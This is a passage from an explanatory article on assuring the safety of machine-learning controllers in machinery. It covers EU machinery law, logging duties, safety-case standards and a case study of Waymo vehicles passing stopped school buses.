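| Contact with a person | Withdraw the claim unless something exceeded the stated bounds | Add it to the count | Find the type of hazard and test more cases of it |

The practical advantage of a hard filter, shown in the second row, is that its proof stays valid when the main controller changes, while a statistical claim about whole trips needs entirely new evidence each time. Brakes wear even when no one modifies the system, so the record also needs a fixed date for the next check.

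### The European Machinery Regulation

EU law partly determines who checks a machine and what the machine must log. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027. It covers the warehouse cart and factory robots, but not cars, which have their own approval rules.

For most machines, the manufacturer assesses the product and declares on its own responsibility that it complies. But for safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", the regulation requires a notified body, an outside organisation with official authority to assess products, to take part in the assessment. The notified body can examine the design and a specimen, approve and supervise the manufacturer's quality system, or verify each machine individually. The rule also applies to a learned system built into a machine, but only that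 system needs the outside assessment.

The notified-body requirement applies only to learned systems that perform a safety function. A cart with a neural network as its main controller and an engineer-written braking filter wouldn't need a notified body on this ground. Manufacturers therefore have a legal reason, as well as a technical one, to keep learned components out of the filter.

The European Union gives arguments for and against outside assessment in the regulation's recitals, which explain its purpose. Manufacturers know their designs best, and about 98% of companies in the sector are small or medium-sized, so outside assessment is a burden. But self-evolving systems depend on data, are opaque and act autonomously, which may make harm more likely and more severe. Manufacturers' knowledge of their designs is a good reason for them to collect the evidence, but a weaker reason for them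 to judge it. An outside assessor may not understand the network any better, but can check where the data came from and whether the test cases were separate from the training set.

A type-examination certificate, which a notified body issues after examining a design, lasts at most five years. The manufacturer must report any modification that may affect compliance, and the notified body must approve it. A developer who retrains a certified safety network every week could therefore need a new approval each time.

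The regulation also covers changes that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan. Whoever makes a "substantial modification" takes on the manufacturer's duties and must assess the affected machine again. A change is substantial only if it creates a hazard or increases a risk, and also requires either new guards or protective devices that call for changes to the existing safety control system, or new measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough. For example, an operator who installs software that makes the cart faster legally becomes the manufacturer if the cart then needs an extra scanner and a change to its safety controller. Software that makes the cart riskier without requiring any such measure is not a substantial modification. The legal trigger for reassessment is therefore narrower than the technical ones in the table above.

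### What the regulation requires machines to record

Annex III of the regulation requires every control system to be able to keep a log of interventions and of the safety software versions uploaded after the sale, for five years after each upload. Self-evolving control systems designed for varying levels of autonomy must also record data on their safety-related decisions and keep it for one year.

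Both logs are kept only to demonstrate to a national authority, if it makes a reasoned request, that the machine complies. The regulation doesn't itself give an injured worker or an outside researcher access to them. It also doesn't list what a record of a decision must contain. A manufacturer could argue that "filter intervened at 10:42" is enough, although nobody could use that to recalculate the cart's stopping distance.

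One year is a short time to keep records for a statistical constraint. A cart that makes 100 trips on each of 250 working days completes 25,000 trips a year, but 30,000 are needed to support a limit of 1 in 10,000. If the operator deletes each record after a year, the records from a single cart never provide enough evidence. Records from a fleet would, and operators are free to keep trip counts for longer.

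The annex also requires that a self-evolving control system not cause the machine to act beyond its defined task and movement space. This is close to a hard constraint, because the annex gives no permitted failure rate. No existing method can prove that a filter working from camera images will meet this requirement, so a manufacturer would need an independent limit on the machine's position.

### Does a frozen network count as self-evolving?

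Most neural networks in machines learn during training and then stay fixed. The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", but whether the term covers these networks affects both the outside assessment and the one-year log. Cristal Standards (2025), a consultancy, notes that the vast majority of deployed AI systems are fixed in this way, and argues that the term covers much more than many technologists would assume.

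The word's ordinary meaning suggests that frozen networks are excluded, because they don't evolve once the machine is in use. Annex III supports this reading by requiring the risk assessment to cover hazards from a machine's "intended evolution" over its lifecycle. A recital also exempts software that is "incapable of learning or evolving".

Under that recital, however, the exempt software must also be programmed only to execute certain automated functions, and nobody programmed a trained network's decisions in the usual sense. The reasons for outside assessment also apply to a frozen network, which is as opaque and as dependent on its data as one that keeps learning. The maze filter described earlier was frozen and still missed the block.

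The wording slightly favours the narrow reading, while the stated purpose favours the broad one. The answer may matter little for some products. Devices that detect people are on a separate list, and a manufacturer that sells one as a separate safety component may assess it without a notified body only if harmonised standards (officially recognised European standards) cover all the relevant requirements. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an explanation from a French workplace safety organisation, reported in August 2026 that no harmonised standards for AI existed yet under the regulation. A separately sold person detector with a frozen network would therefore probably need assessment by a notified body under either reading.

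The dispute matters most for a frozen network that a manufacturer builds into its own machine. Under the narrow reading, the manufacturer could assess the network without an outside body and would have no duty to log its decisions. Until an authority or a court settles the question, the manufacturer should state in the record which reading it chose and why. Keeping the decision log anyway costs little compared with an outside assessment.

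### Regulation 2026/1744

The EU's AI Act of 2024 originally placed duties on high-risk AI in machinery, in addition to those in the machinery rules. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, moved machinery to the part of the Act's annex for products that mainly follow their own sector's rules, so most of the Act's duties no longer apply directly to machinery.

The European Commission must instead add requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation that reflect the AI Act's rules on matters such as risk management, data quality, logging, human oversight and reports of serious incidents. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. Until harmonised standards for AI exist under the Machinery Regulation, manufacturers can use those written for the AI Act.

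The case for the change is that two sets of rules for one machine could overlap or conflict. EUROGIP explains that a manufacturer should in principle no longer need separate assessments for the AI component and the complete machine. The objection is that nobody can yet compare the protection before and after the change, because the Commission still has to write the requirements. EUROGIP also concludes that the effect depends on what those requirements contain.

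Between January 2027 and August 2028, the Machinery Regulation may apply without these AI-specific requirements. The move to sector rules isn't the main cause of this gap, because the regulation that made the move also postponed the AI Act's duties for AI in other products to August 2028. The general safety requirements still apply in full during this period. The technical file for an autonomous machine must also describe, "where appropriate", the data, development and testing behind safety operations that rely on sensors, but this requirement is much less specific than the learned column of the cart's record.

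### Safety cases and missing standards

Each record covers one constraint and can serve as evidence in a safety case, which is a written argument that the whole machine is safe enough for a stated use. A safety case has a main claim supported by smaller claims, with evidence for each. For the cart, the main claim might be that it is acceptably safe in this warehouse. A smaller claim would be that the cart stops in time, with the hard-constraint record as evidence.

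UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, sets out what such a safety case should contain. Developers have to justify their own criteria, because the standard doesn't prescribe a particular test or a maximum crash rate. They also have to submit the argument to independent assessment and monitor indicators that would show a claim to be false. For the cart, a suitable indicator would be whether any measured stop is weaker than 1.9 m/s².

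This flexibility suits new machines that have no standard test, but the people who write a safety case usually want it to succeed. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that its safety case had missed the danger, partly because those involved had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. Indicators help because the developer has to commit in advance to what would count as a failure.

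Standards for learned safety functions are less mature. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, gives guidance on AI in functional safety but sets no requirements. It sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are enough for the first, additional measures can close the gap for the second, and no known measures are sufficient for the third. A small neural barrier function with a completed proof could reasonably be placed in the first or second class. A filter that works from camera images would be hard to place in the first. ISO and IEC have been working on TS 22440, which is meant to contain requirements.

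Standards have a gap for humanoids, because the usual emergency stop can make them fall. ISO has been drafting ISO 25785-1 for industrial robots that have to balance actively. Compliance with standards is voluntary under the Machinery Regulation, so a manufacturer can sell a humanoid that follows no standard if the technical file shows that the robot meets the legal requirements. A controlled crouch could meet them, because an emergency stop must work as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks" and may trigger protective movements where necessary. The most difficult part for the manufacturer would be showing that the crouch works when the robot has a fault.

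### Waymo and the school buses

In Texas, a driver who meets a stopped school bus with active stop signals must stop and stay stopped. The rule has no permitted failure rate. Waymo's driverless cars must follow it using software that relies on learned perception, so the case involves all three kinds of record.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, opened an investigation on 17 October 2025 after a Waymo car drove around a stopped school bus. Media reports prompted the investigation, not a report from the company (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). Two months later, Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles because cars that were stopped or stopping for a bus sometimes proceeded before its signals had ended (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025). All affected cars had already received an update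 by then.

The violations continued, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026), a Reuters report from March. In one of the January incidents in Austin, the car first stopped for the bus. Other vehicles then passed the bus, and the car prompted a remote human assistant to confirm whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered no, and the car drove past. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, is examining the Austin cases. Talk 1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* reports that the agency later added an incident from 25 March.

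In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the update was adequate. It covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the update, but opening an inquiry does not mean that NHTSA has found that the update failed.

A hard-constraint record would have begun with the exact rule. Many of these cars would have passed a test of whether they stop for a bus, because the defect appeared when they had to remain stopped. The record would also have listed everything that could release the car from its stop, including a remote assistant's answer. In the January case, the car always had a safe command available, which was to stay where it was. An auditor could have asked why one mistaken "no" was enough to override the rule,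 and whether the car should move while its own sensors or a second person contradicted that answer.

The first confirmed violation would have refuted a hard claim, and the completed recall wouldn't have restored the claim, because it showed only that every car had the new software, not that the software worked. Government Technology quotes a letter in which the Austin school district made the same point after a car passed a bus while a student was still in the road.

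The statistical record needs to include how many times Waymo's cars met a stopped school bus. The public figures measure miles driven instead, and most of those miles involve no school bus. The Truth About Cars' *NHTSA Investigating Waymo Self-Driving Cabs After School Bus Incident* repeats NHTSA's estimate of two million miles a week, from which the regulator inferred that earlier violations were likely. Texas officials counted at least 19 illegal passes between the start of the school year and the December recall. If the cars met 1,000 stopped buses in that time, they failed at least 1.9% of the time. If they met 100,000, the rate was at least 0.019%.

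Without this number, the statement that most incidents came after the update is also hard to interpret. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* dates the affected software from a release on 20 August 2025, and Waymo finished the update on 17 November. That period contains about 60 school days, and the year after the update has roughly three times as many. If NHTSA counted all incidents from both periods, and the cars met school buses equally often per day in each, an update that halved the violation rate would still leave about 60% of the incidents after it. The figures are therefore compatible with an update that helped a good deal, but not with one that removed the problem, as an absolute rule requires.

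The record for the learned constraint would have listed each kind of failure separately. A car may fail to detect the bus, misread its signals, read them correctly but start too early, or accept a wrong answer from a person. Each failure needs a different repair, but a single violation rate combines them. Testers could have shown the software the same bus with its signals on and off, and then with the signals on and other cars driving past. The second test matters because, in January, other traffic passed the bus before the car sent its question to the assistant.

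The record would also have shown which software version each car was running at the time of an incident. The recall starts with one release, which suggests that an update introduced the defect or made it worse. In that case, the August release should have triggered new tests with school buses before the cars used it near schools.

Waymo probably holds most of this information. In December 2025, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* asked Waymo for material to establish the scope of the problem and identify similar incidents. But NHTSA's total count is not public, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out, so outsiders can't check the result. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman judged that the recall had not fully solved the problem and expected the final accident report to take 12 to 24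 months.

Waymo replies that it has received no citations since March. That is encouraging, but a violation leads to a citation only if someone records it and an authority acts on it, so there may have been violations that were not cited. The period also includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run.
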